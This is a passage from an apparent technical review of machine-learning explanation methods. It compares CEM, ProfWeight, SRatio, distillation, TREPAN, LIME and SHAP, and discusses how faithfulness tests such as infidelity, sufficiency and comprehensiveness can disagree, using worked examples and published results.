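Dhurandhar and colleagues developed the model-agnostic version for tabular data in 2019. It estimates the gradient by nudging the input in 50 random directions and recording how the scores change. It repeats this for 100 steps, so one search takes about 5,000 queries. Their bound on the error of these estimates assumes a smooth model, but they tested the method on decision trees and forests. The scores of these models change in jumps, so a small nudge often doesn't change a tree's output.

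If the user doesn't supply "no signal" values, the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. Seldon also uses the median by default. Categories have no natural order, so the 2019 version orders them by rarity. If 11 people in a data set rent, 6 own their home and 1 lives with relatives, the three categories become 0, 0.5 and 1. Living with relatives then counts as a stronger signal than owning a home, even if both have the same effect on the model's output.

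An example from German credit data shows the kind of explanation an applicant like Bob might receive. The pertinent positive was that the bank would still have rejected the application if the applicant had owed less on credit cards and hadn't needed a co-applicant. The pertinent negative was that the bank would have approved someone with more money in a current account, a lower instalment rate, and no dependants. Bob could act on some of this, but he can't change the fact that he has children.

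Two experts, one in finance and one in neuroscience, each rated 50 explanations of a decision tree without knowing which method had produced them.

| Explanations rated reasonable, out of 50 | CEM (model-agnostic) | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, pertinent positives | 41 | 34 |
| Finance, pertinent negatives | 39 | 15 |
| Smell of molecules, pertinent positives | 43 | 34 |
| Smell of molecules, pertinent negatives | 40 | 18 |

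The gaps are larger than in the invoice study, and the blinding makes them more credible. But LIME doesn't produce pertinent negatives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues built a substitute by resetting every feature with a positive coefficient to its "no signal" value. On five data sets, this changed the predicted class only 9% to 49% of the time. The experts were right to dislike the substitute, but its failure is little evidence about the quality of LIME's own explanations.

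The researchers compared CEM's answers with the path each input took through the tree. In more than 80% of the cases from two of the data sets, pertinent positives mostly matched the splits near the top, which many inputs share, while pertinent negatives matched those near the bottom. This makes sense, because a small change usually affects only the last few decisions. It also means that a pertinent negative may describe a fine detail of the model and leave out the main factors in its decision.

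### Tests by other groups

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of eleven counterfactual methods, is the most detailed independent test of CEM. CEM found a valid change for every case, taking about a second for each. Among the methods that treat features as independent, it made the smallest total changes. The results for a neural network on two of the data sets also show the drawbacks. In these results, a change is unnecessary if the new prediction stays the same when that change alone is reversed.

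| Method | Unnecessary changes per case (income data) | Neighbours with the same prediction (income data) | Unnecessary changes per case (credit data) | Neighbours with the same prediction (credit data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 3.96 | 26% | 5.46 | 95% |
| CEM with autoencoder | 9.68 | 12% | 8.40 | 100% |
| DiCE | 0.53 | 71% | 0.58 | 90% |

The DiCE method offers several different counterfactuals for each case. CEM made about four or five unnecessary changes per case, as one would expect from a penalty that favours many small changes over one large one. Its explanations minimise the total size of the changes but not the number a person has to read.

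The "neighbours" columns give the share of the five most similar real people who get the same prediction as the altered case. A low share suggests that the altered case is unusual. The autoencoder should have raised this share, but it lowered it on the income data and led to more unnecessary changes on both data sets. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a somewhat different type of autoencoder from the original, so the result may not hold for every version of CEM, but it suggests that users should check whether the autoencoder helps on their own data.

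CEM also has no way to hold a feature fixed. In the income data, Pawelczyk and colleagues marked age, sex and race as features that no method should alter, but CEM altered an average of 0.66 of them per person. These changes may help an auditor see that the prediction is sensitive to race or sex, but they are useless as advice to the person concerned.

Later methods have similar tradeoffs. *CEL* (2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 data sets and found none that was best at everything. Some of the methods that stayed closest to the original input produced cases in regions with little real data. MC-LIME, which *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses alongside CEM, deals with the unnecessary changes more directly. It tries changing one of LIME's features at a time, then pairs, and so on until the prediction flips.

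CEM can be much slower on larger models. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) applied it to networks that predict whether students will pass an online course, using 42 features for each week. They report that the counterfactual methods, CEM and DiCE, took 30 minutes per student. To compare CEM with LIME and SHAP, they turned each pertinent negative into a set of importance scores by multiplying the change in each feature by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between students. Dhurandhar and colleagues (2019) had divided by the standard deviation instead. The two formulas can rank the same features in opposite orders, so a ranking based on CEM depends partly on the choice of formula, which isn't part of CEM itself.

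## Does ProfWeight explain the original model or build a better simple one?

LIME, SHAP and CEM describe the predictions of a model that stays in use, while ProfWeight produces a second model. It uses a trained neural network to work out which training examples are easy, then retrains a simple model, such as a decision tree, with more emphasis on those examples. Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* because some practical settings call for simple models. An engineer in a chip factory may trust decision trees and little else, and a drone may not have enough memory for a large network.

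### Probes and confidence profiles

A neural network transforms its input one layer at a time. ProfWeight attaches a *probe* to a layer to measure how much that layer's output already reveals about the right answer. The probe is a linear classifier that uses this output to compute a probability for each class. Training the probes doesn't change the network.

For each training example, ProfWeight records the probability that each probe gives to the true label. These probabilities, in order from the first layer to the last, are the example's *confidence profile*. A neatly written 4 gets high confidence from the early layers onward, while a badly written one may get it only near the end, or never.

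The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network, then train a probe on each of its layers.
2. Train the simple model in the ordinary way, with every example counting equally, and measure its accuracy.
3. Keep only the probes that beat the simple model by at least a margin α, which the user sets.
4. Give each example a weight equal to the average probability that these probes assign to its true label.
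5. Retrain the simple model with the weights, so that a mistake on an example with weight 0.8 costs twice as much as one with weight 0.4.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had 18 probes, whose accuracy rose from 29.8% at the first to 84.5% at the last. If the simple model is right 78% of the time and α is close to zero, only the last five probes qualify. Suppose they give a clear photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 for "cat". The photograph's weight is their average, 0.86. A blurred one with probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.65 gets a weight of 0.30, so the clear photograph counts almost three times as much.

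With the last probe alone, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.65, which are much closer together. With a very accurate network, the weights would be even closer, because its final confidence is near 1 for almost every example. Nearly equal weights have almost no effect on the retraining, so ProfWeight also uses earlier layers.

In a second version, a small neural network learns to turn the confidences into weights. Training alternates between fitting the simple model with the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the simple model's weighted error. Setting every weight to zero would reduce that error to zero, so a penalty keeps the average weight close to 1.

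### Why hard examples count for less

Steering the simple model away from the hardest examples can help because its size is fixed. A shallow tree has only a few branches, and using one of them on a strange example leaves fewer for everything else. *Interpretability and performance* (2018), IBM's own account of the method for general readers, adds that if even an accurate network can't classify an example, the example's label is close to random, and a simple model is unlikely to get it right.

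Boosting, a common way to build tree ensembles, does the opposite and puts more weight on examples that earlier trees got wrong. It can do this because it keeps adding trees.

The conference reviewers of the paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues weren't entirely convinced. One reviewer could easily imagine the opposite intuition, that hard examples are the most useful because they show exactly where one class ends and another begins, and thought the case for the method rested more on its results than on its theory. Another asked what happens to the hard examples if the simple model concentrates on the easy ones. Presumably the model gets many of the hard ones wrong. That is a reasonable tradeoff for higher average accuracy, but a hospital might not accept it if the hard cases were the rare diseases.

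### The results of 2018

The more striking of the two experiments used data on 100,023 wafers from a chip factory. The task was to predict whether a machine had etched too little metal from a wafer, too much, or an amount within specification, based on 5,104 measurements such as gas pressures and acid concentrations. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the wafers and tested on the rest.

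For CIFAR-10, the simple models were smaller neural networks, from about a fifth to two thirds the size of the original. The table gives accuracy on the test data for the decision tree and for the smallest and largest of these networks.

| Training method | Wafers (decision tree) | CIFAR-10 (smallest network) | CIFAR-10 (largest of the small networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
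| Distillation | 75.6% | 65.8% | 77.3% |
| Tree extraction | 77.5% | – | – |
| Weights from the last layer only | 77.1% | 76.3% | 82.1% |
| ProfWeight, averaged weights | 87.3% | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| ProfWeight, learned weights | 87.4% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| *Original network* | *91.2%* | *84.5%* | *84.5%* |

On the wafers, ProfWeight closed about three quarters of the gap between the tree and the network. The engineer then looked at the most important features in the improved tree and began to control the acid concentrations more tightly. The number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, which is worth a lot of money in that industry. There was no comparison group, so something else in the factory may have contributed. The data are also proprietary, so the largest gain in the paper is the hardest for others to check.

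The gains on CIFAR-10 were about two to four points. Weights from the last layer alone, without the probes on earlier layers, did almost as well. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest this was because their network, trained on only 30,000 photographs, wasn't accurate enough to be confident about everything.

### Was distillation a fair rival?

Distillation is the best-known way to transfer what a large model has learned to a small one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) train the small model to reproduce the large model's probabilities instead of only the correct labels. The probabilities also show which wrong answers are more plausible. For example, a model may assign a very low probability to a photograph of a BMW being a garbage truck, but a far lower one to it being a carrot.

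A trained network's probabilities are often so close to 0 and 1 that this information has little effect. Hinton and colleagues flatten the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a *temperature* before converting them. If two classes have raw scores 2 points apart, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 4. In their test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, while a small network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20.

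It is therefore surprising that distillation did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, by more than seven points for the smallest network. The setup may explain this. Dhurandhar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities (to 0.98 and 0.02 in the example above) instead of flattening them. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes the standard method as using a temperature above 1 and a second term that rewards predicting the true label. Hinton and colleagues found that this term helped significantly, but the ProfWeight paper describes training on the network's probabilities alone.

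The missing term probably mattered because the small networks trained on 20,000 photographs that were not in the large network's training data, and the large network misclassified about 3,100 of them. Distillation trained the small networks to reproduce those mistakes, while ProfWeight trained them on the true labels.

Dhurandhar and colleagues chose the distillation temperature by testing values up to 50 on separate data. For the largest of the small networks, accuracy varied between 68% and 77% with no clear trend, and the two best temperatures were 0.5 and 40.5. This looks more like a training problem than a limit of distillation. ProfWeight improved on ordinary training, but the experiment is weak evidence that it is better than distillation.

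### SRatio and later tests

ProfWeight needs a neural network with layers to probe. It also doesn't account for what the simple model already knows, so it may put a lot of weight on examples that model can already classify. *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2020) addresses both problems with a successor called SRatio, which weights each example by the complex model's average confidence in the true label divided by the simple model's confidence in it.

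The clear photograph of a cat has an average of 0.86, so its weight is 0.91 if the simple model's confidence is 0.95, and 1.72 if that confidence is only 0.50. SRatio therefore gives the most weight to examples that are easy for the complex model and moderately hard for the simple one. If the ratio exceeds a limit, SRatio sets the weight to zero, which excludes the example from training.

With SRatio, the complex model can also be a tree ensemble. Instead of probes, SRatio then uses partial versions of the ensemble, such as the first 10 trees, the first 20, and so on up to 100. SRatio was the best method in 16 of 27 combinations of data and models, and tied for best in the other 11. In one case, the error of a single decision tree fell from 4.49% to 4.06%, matching an ensemble of 100 boosted trees. Many of the other gains were small. On CIFAR-10, SRatio beat ProfWeight by less than a point.

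Few other groups seem to have published tests of ProfWeight, but the French banking group BPCE has. Its paper, *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022), compared ProfWeight with five forms of distillation on public data, using decision trees of nine depths. ProfWeight did best on positions from the game Connect-4, where it raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. A form of distillation did best on income data, and no method made much difference on handwritten digits.

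They also tried both approaches on about a million online card payments, of which 0.07% were fraudulent. The gain they report there came from distillation, which added more than ten points to a score combining money saved with false alarms avoided. Their trees generally did at least as well after distillation as before, which is another reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 baseline. On the public data, ProfWeight gained about three points at most, far less than the 13 it gained on the wafers.

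### Accuracy is not agreement

All these results measure how often the simple model is right, but a simple model that explains a network should match the network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

ProfWeight trains the simple model on the true labels and uses the network only to decide how much each example counts, so nothing in the method aims to make the two models agree. If the network confidently misclassifies a photograph, its confidence in the true label is low, so the photograph gets little weight. The simple model therefore learns least from the cases where the network fails, and it learns the correct answer to them. This is sensible for building a good model, but someone looking for the network's faults needs the opposite.

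Neither the paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues nor its supplement reports how often the simple models agree with the network, and the accuracy figures give only a range. On the wafers, the ProfWeight tree was right 87.3% of the time and the network 91.2%, so they agreed on between 78.5% and 96.1% of wafers. For the ordinary tree, the range is 65.5% to 83.1%. ProfWeight probably brought the tree closer to the network, but the published figures don't prove it because these ranges overlap.

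Other methods do aim at agreement with the original model. Their developers measure it as *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the simple model gives the same answer as the original. Distillation is one such method when it uses only the original model's outputs. Craven and Shavlik introduced an older one, TREPAN, in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree using the network's answers as labels. An ordinary tree has fewer examples to learn from as it branches, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and label them with the network, so it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. It always expands the branch with the most potential to reduce disagreement with the network.

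| Data | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data in the second row, TREPAN's tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network's predictions, so the table needs a separate column for fidelity.

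Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use a similar approach that works with black-box access to any model. Their trees had higher fidelity than ordinary trees on all the problems they compared. On one problem, a random forest predicted prostate cancer outcomes with an F1 score of only 0.749, and the extracted tree matched the forest's predictions with a score of 0.900. An auditor would want a fairly faithful copy like this, even of a mediocre model.

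This was the "tree extraction" method that ProfWeight beat on the wafers, with 87.3% accuracy to 77.5%. Accuracy is ProfWeight's goal, whereas tree extraction aims to imitate the original model.

### ProfWeight on the urgency rule

The two-symptom model shows what a user might miss. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, and a network has learned the urgency rule perfectly. The simple model is a tree with a single split. The best such tree uses only fever and classifies patients who have one as urgent.

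Suppose also that the network's early layers respond mainly to fever, and only its later layers combine fever with cough. The average confidence might then be 0.9 for the patients who fit the simple pattern and 0.4 for the exceptions.

| Patients | Number | Network | One-split tree | ProfWeight's weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever only | 40 | Urgent | Urgent | 0.9 | 36 |
| Cough only | 10 | Urgent | Not urgent | 0.4 | 4 |
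| Both symptoms | 20 | Not urgent | Urgent | 0.4 | 8 |
| Neither | 30 | Not urgent | Not urgent | 0.9 | 27 |

The tree disagrees with the network on 30 of the 100 patients. Retraining with ProfWeight's weights produces the same tree, because splitting on cough instead would still be worse. The tree only looks better because weighting lowers its error rate from 30% to 16% (12 out of a total weight of 75). SRatio gives the exceptions more weight than ProfWeight does, but it also produces the fever rule.

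The patient with both symptoms is one of the 30. The tree classifies her as urgent and implies that curing her fever would change that. The network classifies her as not urgent, but would classify her as urgent if her fever were cured.

A one-split tree trained to imitate the network would be no better, since a perfect network's answers match the true labels. But its developers would report a fidelity of 70%, so the doctor would know that the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of cases. A tree with a second level of splits could represent the whole rule under either approach.

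The two approaches can produce different trees when the network is wrong. Suppose the network had learned that *any* symptom makes a patient urgent. A two-level tree trained on its answers would show this mistake. ProfWeight's two-level tree would class patients with both symptoms as not urgent, however little weight those patients had, because that is their true label. Anyone who read this tree as an explanation of the network would conclude that the network handles these patients correctly.

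### The case for calling it an explanation

Arya and colleagues nevertheless class ProfWeight as a global surrogate and suggest it to the bank executive. There is some case for this, because the weights carry information from the network into the tree. The improved tree may therefore reflect patterns that the network picks up early and uses with confidence. If both models are accurate, they must also agree on most inputs.

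However, the same paper elsewhere describes ProfWeight as a way to improve the interpretable model's performance. IBM's patent document on the method, *Simple models using confidence profiles*, also presents it as a way to improve simple models. Arya and colleagues mention another option for the executive, which is to train a small set of rules on the complex model's own predictions. That would suit her better, because the bank could measure how closely the rules matched the model.

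A developer may learn more about the network from the confidence profiles than from the retrained tree. The profiles show which examples the network can classify from its early layers, which need its full depth, and which it never gets right. On CIFAR-10 they would be the only explanation available, because the retrained models were also neural networks that people can't interpret.

### Using the simple model itself

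Whether ProfWeight explains the original network matters less if the simple model replaces that network. A tree that makes the decisions itself shows how they are made, so it doesn't have to be faithful to another model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use an interpretable model in place of a black box when a decision can seriously harm someone.

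Part of Rudin's argument is that even close imitation isn't enough. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. A surrogate can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could match it fairly well with a rule based on race, and a defendant would then read that his race had raised his predicted risk, even though the model never used race. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions". Her objection applies to both TREPAN and ProfWeight.

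She also denies that simple models have to be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, the commercial tool for scoring defendants, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is as accurate. Semenova, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, offer a reason in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). When chance plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in reoffending, complicated models fit the noise and do worse on new cases. Analysts who notice the problem switch to simpler types of model. A larger share of those models perform about as well as the best of their type, so it is easier to find one that is both simple and good.

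ProfWeight's results give this view some support. ProfWeight found a decision tree with 87% accuracy on the wafers, where ordinary training had reached 74%. In the SRatio experiments on ovarian cancer data, a plain linear classifier had an error of 1.6%, while the two tree ensembles meant to improve it had errors of 4.7% and 6.3%. But the improved wafer tree was still less accurate than the network. A factory that switched to the tree would misclassify about 13 wafers in every hundred instead of 9, and would have to decide whether being able to read the model was worth the extra errors.

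## Do the methods agree, and can a test show which one is faithful?

The four methods give these answers for the patient with a fever and a cough, who has a score of 2 and is not urgent.

| Method | Answer | Is it true of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (narrow kernel) | Each symptom lowers her score by 3 | Yes, if only one symptom changes |
| SHAP (compared with no symptoms) | Each symptom adds 1 to her score | Yes, as a way to divide the 2 points |
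| CEM | Nothing has to be present, and no addition would make her urgent | Yes |
| ProfWeight (one-split tree) | She is urgent because she has a fever | No |

LIME and SHAP give results with opposite signs, but both are right because they measure different things. CEM is also right, and only ProfWeight's tree is wrong about the model. You can tell this only from the full table of scores, which nobody has for a real model.

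Agreement between methods can also mislead. If LIME weights all samples equally, it gives each symptom +1, as SHAP does. A doctor might take this as confirmation that the fever makes the patient's case more urgent, but curing the fever would raise her score to 5.

Some disagreement is noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that small differences between runs of Kernel SHAP can change which features rank highest. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) guards against this by first comparing repeated runs of the same method on the same input. It then counts a later difference as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between those runs.

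### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

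The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- *Rank agreement* is the share that appear in the same position in both.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that appear in both with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

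The other two measures compare how the explanations order any chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If LIME lists income, debt and age, in that order, and SHAP lists debt, income and age, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is a third.

LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85 on photographs. On news articles, most pairs among the six methods tested had a rank agreement below 0.1. Agreement on tables fell in between, and was lower on credit data with 20 features than on the COMPAS data with seven. The high agreement on photographs may not mean much, because the features were ready-made outlines of objects and each photograph probably had only a few to rank.

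Methods can also agree by chance. The COMPAS data has seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 on this data would therefore be no better than guessing.

More recent comparisons need the same caution. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a model trained on consumer loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but random lists from the model's 17 columns would share about six. They put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order, a correlation of 0.43, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The SHAP results came from 100 applicants and the LIME results from 50, so differences between the applicants may explain some of the disagreement.

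*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that, on the German credit data, several versions of SHAP gave the same top ten features, and LIME's top ten included six of them. If the models used the data's usual 20 features, two random lists of ten would share five on average.

### What people do when explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 researchers and practitioners, 14 of whom had seen methods disagree in their own work. Seven resolved the disagreements with a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way to resolve them. Together, these 12 people make up the 86% that the paper reports as having an arbitrary rule or none. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

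The participants also saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two methods and they thought the explanations disagreed. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because its paper was newer. Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

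Pratama and Tseng instead put the two methods' scores on a common scale and averaged them, hoping that agreement between the methods would suppress errors specific to one. Averaging could reduce noise, but it doesn't help when the methods measure different things. For the patient with both symptoms, averaging −3 and +1 gives −1, which is neither the effect of a symptom nor its share of the score.

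### The same kind of fit over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain much of this disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, fit a simple model to the original one near a given input. LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in the *neighbourhood*, meaning which altered copies of the input they use and how much weight they give each one.

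Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If even the best simple model must miss the original by some amount somewhere, then any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood misses by at least that amount in another. For the sickness score, this amount is 2 points, because every weighted sum of fever and cough gets at least one of the four patients wrong by 2 points or more.

If the original model is itself a weighted sum, the theorem no longer rules out a perfect fit everywhere. Han and colleagues therefore suggest a basic check of whether a method can recover a model this simple. On tables of continuous numbers, LIME and Kernel SHAP recovered each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is an error only if the user wanted the weight alone.

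The theory also suggests that explanations should agree more when the model is closer to a weighted sum. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two gradient-based methods, which they thought might make the networks more linear. Agreement also rose between methods that were not part of the penalty, including LIME and SHAP. On one data set, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Such consensus makes the choice of method matter less, but Schwarzschild and colleagues say it does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

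### Testing against a known answer

The most direct test is to explain a model whose important features researchers already know. LIME passed an easy version of this test in 2016, when it recovered over 90% of the words that simple text classifiers used.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* describes a harder test. The model predicted whether survey respondents had ever had a heart attack by adding up visible contributions, so the researchers could calculate its overall feature importances exactly. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the exact ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. Kernel SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63, however many samples it had. LIME's top ten features had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true top ten,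 meaning it found about six of them.

The result favours SHAP, but the test compares averages of local explanations with a global ranking. LIME's coefficients can be correct for each person and still not average out to that ranking. The researchers are right that LIME never converged on the true answer, but it may have been converging on a correct measure of something other than the global ranking.

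Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to a common version of this test, which treats the weights of a linear model as the correct explanation for every input. Suppose a bank's model gives income the largest weight. SHAP still gives income a score of zero for an applicant who earns exactly the average, and the test would count this as a mistake. The test can also fail to distinguish very different models. If it checks only the order and signs of two features, an explanation gets the same mark whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01.

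### Deleting the features that are supposed to matter

Other tests need no known answer. They change the input and check whether the model's score responds as the explanation suggests it should. Two of the best known apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features R:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score after deleting R. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on those features.
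- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score after deleting everything except R. A small fall suggests that those features are enough by themselves.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rate the same explanation in opposite ways. In an earlier example, a bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her income scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because her guarantor would still get her the loan. If the bank required both, the same explanation would score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

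*Infidelity* tests the size of the attributions as well:

infidelity = average of [ φ · I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here f is the model, x is the input, and I is a change that the test subtracts from the input. φ · I is the fall in the score that the attributions φ predict, and the second part is the actual fall. A lower result is better, but it depends on which changes the test makes. For the patient with both symptoms:

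| Change to the input | Actual fall in score | LIME's prediction | SHAP's prediction | LIME's infidelity | SHAP's infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one symptom | −3 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 16 |
| Remove both symptoms | 2 | −6 | 2 | 64 | 0 |

LIME does better on the first test and SHAP on the second, so the ranking depends on which changes the test makes. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with a neural network that predicts life expectancy. LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best methods when the test replaced features with zero, but two gradient-based methods were best when it added random noise.

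Deletion also creates inputs unlike the ones the model was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason even if the deleted features didn't matter. One remedy, called *Remove and Retrain* (ROAR), is to delete the supposedly important features from the data, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The reduced inputs are then no longer unfamiliar, because the new model has learned from them. But Krishna and colleagues point out that a user who can't access the model can't retrain it.

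The retrained model may also work differently from the original. In the earlier example of two identical columns, the model used only x1. Without x1, a retrained model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the test would suggest that x1 never mattered. ROAR therefore reveals more about which information in the data is irreplaceable than about what the original model used.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which uses real examples instead of altered inputs and measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. But in the two-column case, x2 predicts the output as well as x1, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named only x2, the column the model doesn't use. The two versions of SHAP differ on the same choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

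### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model that scores 20 when all four of its features are present. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, which I label A, B and C, and use each explanation's top two features for the deletion tests.

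| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. A predicts the effect of every single deletion exactly, but its top two features score only 1 by themselves. B's top two score 7, the most of the three pairs. Deleting C's top two lowers the score most, even though deleting either one alone barely changes it. Unlike with the sickness score, adding a feature never lowers this model's score.

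Shanklin and colleagues argue that a test of faithfulness has to specify three things:

1. *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to compare with the original.
2. *Assessment*: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
3. *Aggregation*: how to combine the results into one number, such as an average or a correlation.

They describe eight existing tests in these terms. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the original input with a single input that lacks the chosen features, so there is nothing to average. A larger fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Retraining doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

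They think the tests differ because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and nobody can check the list without first deciding which one it means. They argue that this decision should depend on what the explanation is for, and give the example of the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. This seems right to me, and it means that a claim such as "SHAP is more faithful than LIME" is incomplete without a purpose and a test.

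Tests also give conflicting results in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research in which several popular faithfulness measures were only weakly correlated, and the method that ranked first on one often ranked last on another. The paper recommends using several measures and reporting where their results differ. This is better than reporting only the most favorable result, but users still have to decide which result matters.

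### Tests on equally good models

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the right output. They can use a *metamorphic test*, which checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should. For example, adding a filter to a flight search should never produce more flights. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applied this idea to SHAP and LIME. A *Rashomon set* is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently.

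They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of California house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then explained 50 predictions from each model and tested whether the explanations matched the model's behaviour. The table shows how often three of their expectations failed.

| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
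|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| The top two features' effects are in roughly the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| When two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |

The first expectation is the easiest to meet, since it compares only the two ends of the ranking. A random ranking would fail about half the time, and both methods did better, so their rankings contain real information about the models. But on the wine data, both got this comparison wrong for at least one prediction in five. The correlation between the full ranking and the features' actual effects was about 0.6 to 0.7 for houses and only 0.3 for wine. On both data sets, the size of an attribution was a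 poor guide to the size of the effect.

The last row suggests that when SHAP gives two models different top features, the models often don't differ in the way the explanations imply. LIME rarely gave models different top features. In the wine data, it ranked the same feature first for all 27 models in nearly every case. That feature may dominate in all the models, or LIME may be failing to show differences between them. Spieker and colleagues say that their tests can't determine which is true.

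They also say that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. For example, SHAP correctly gives the applicant with an average income zero for income, but shifting her income would still change her score, so the first test could count a correct SHAP value as a failure. A failure does mean that the user can't rely on this ranking to predict the effect of this kind of shift, which is useful to know for someone like Bob, who wants to know what to change.

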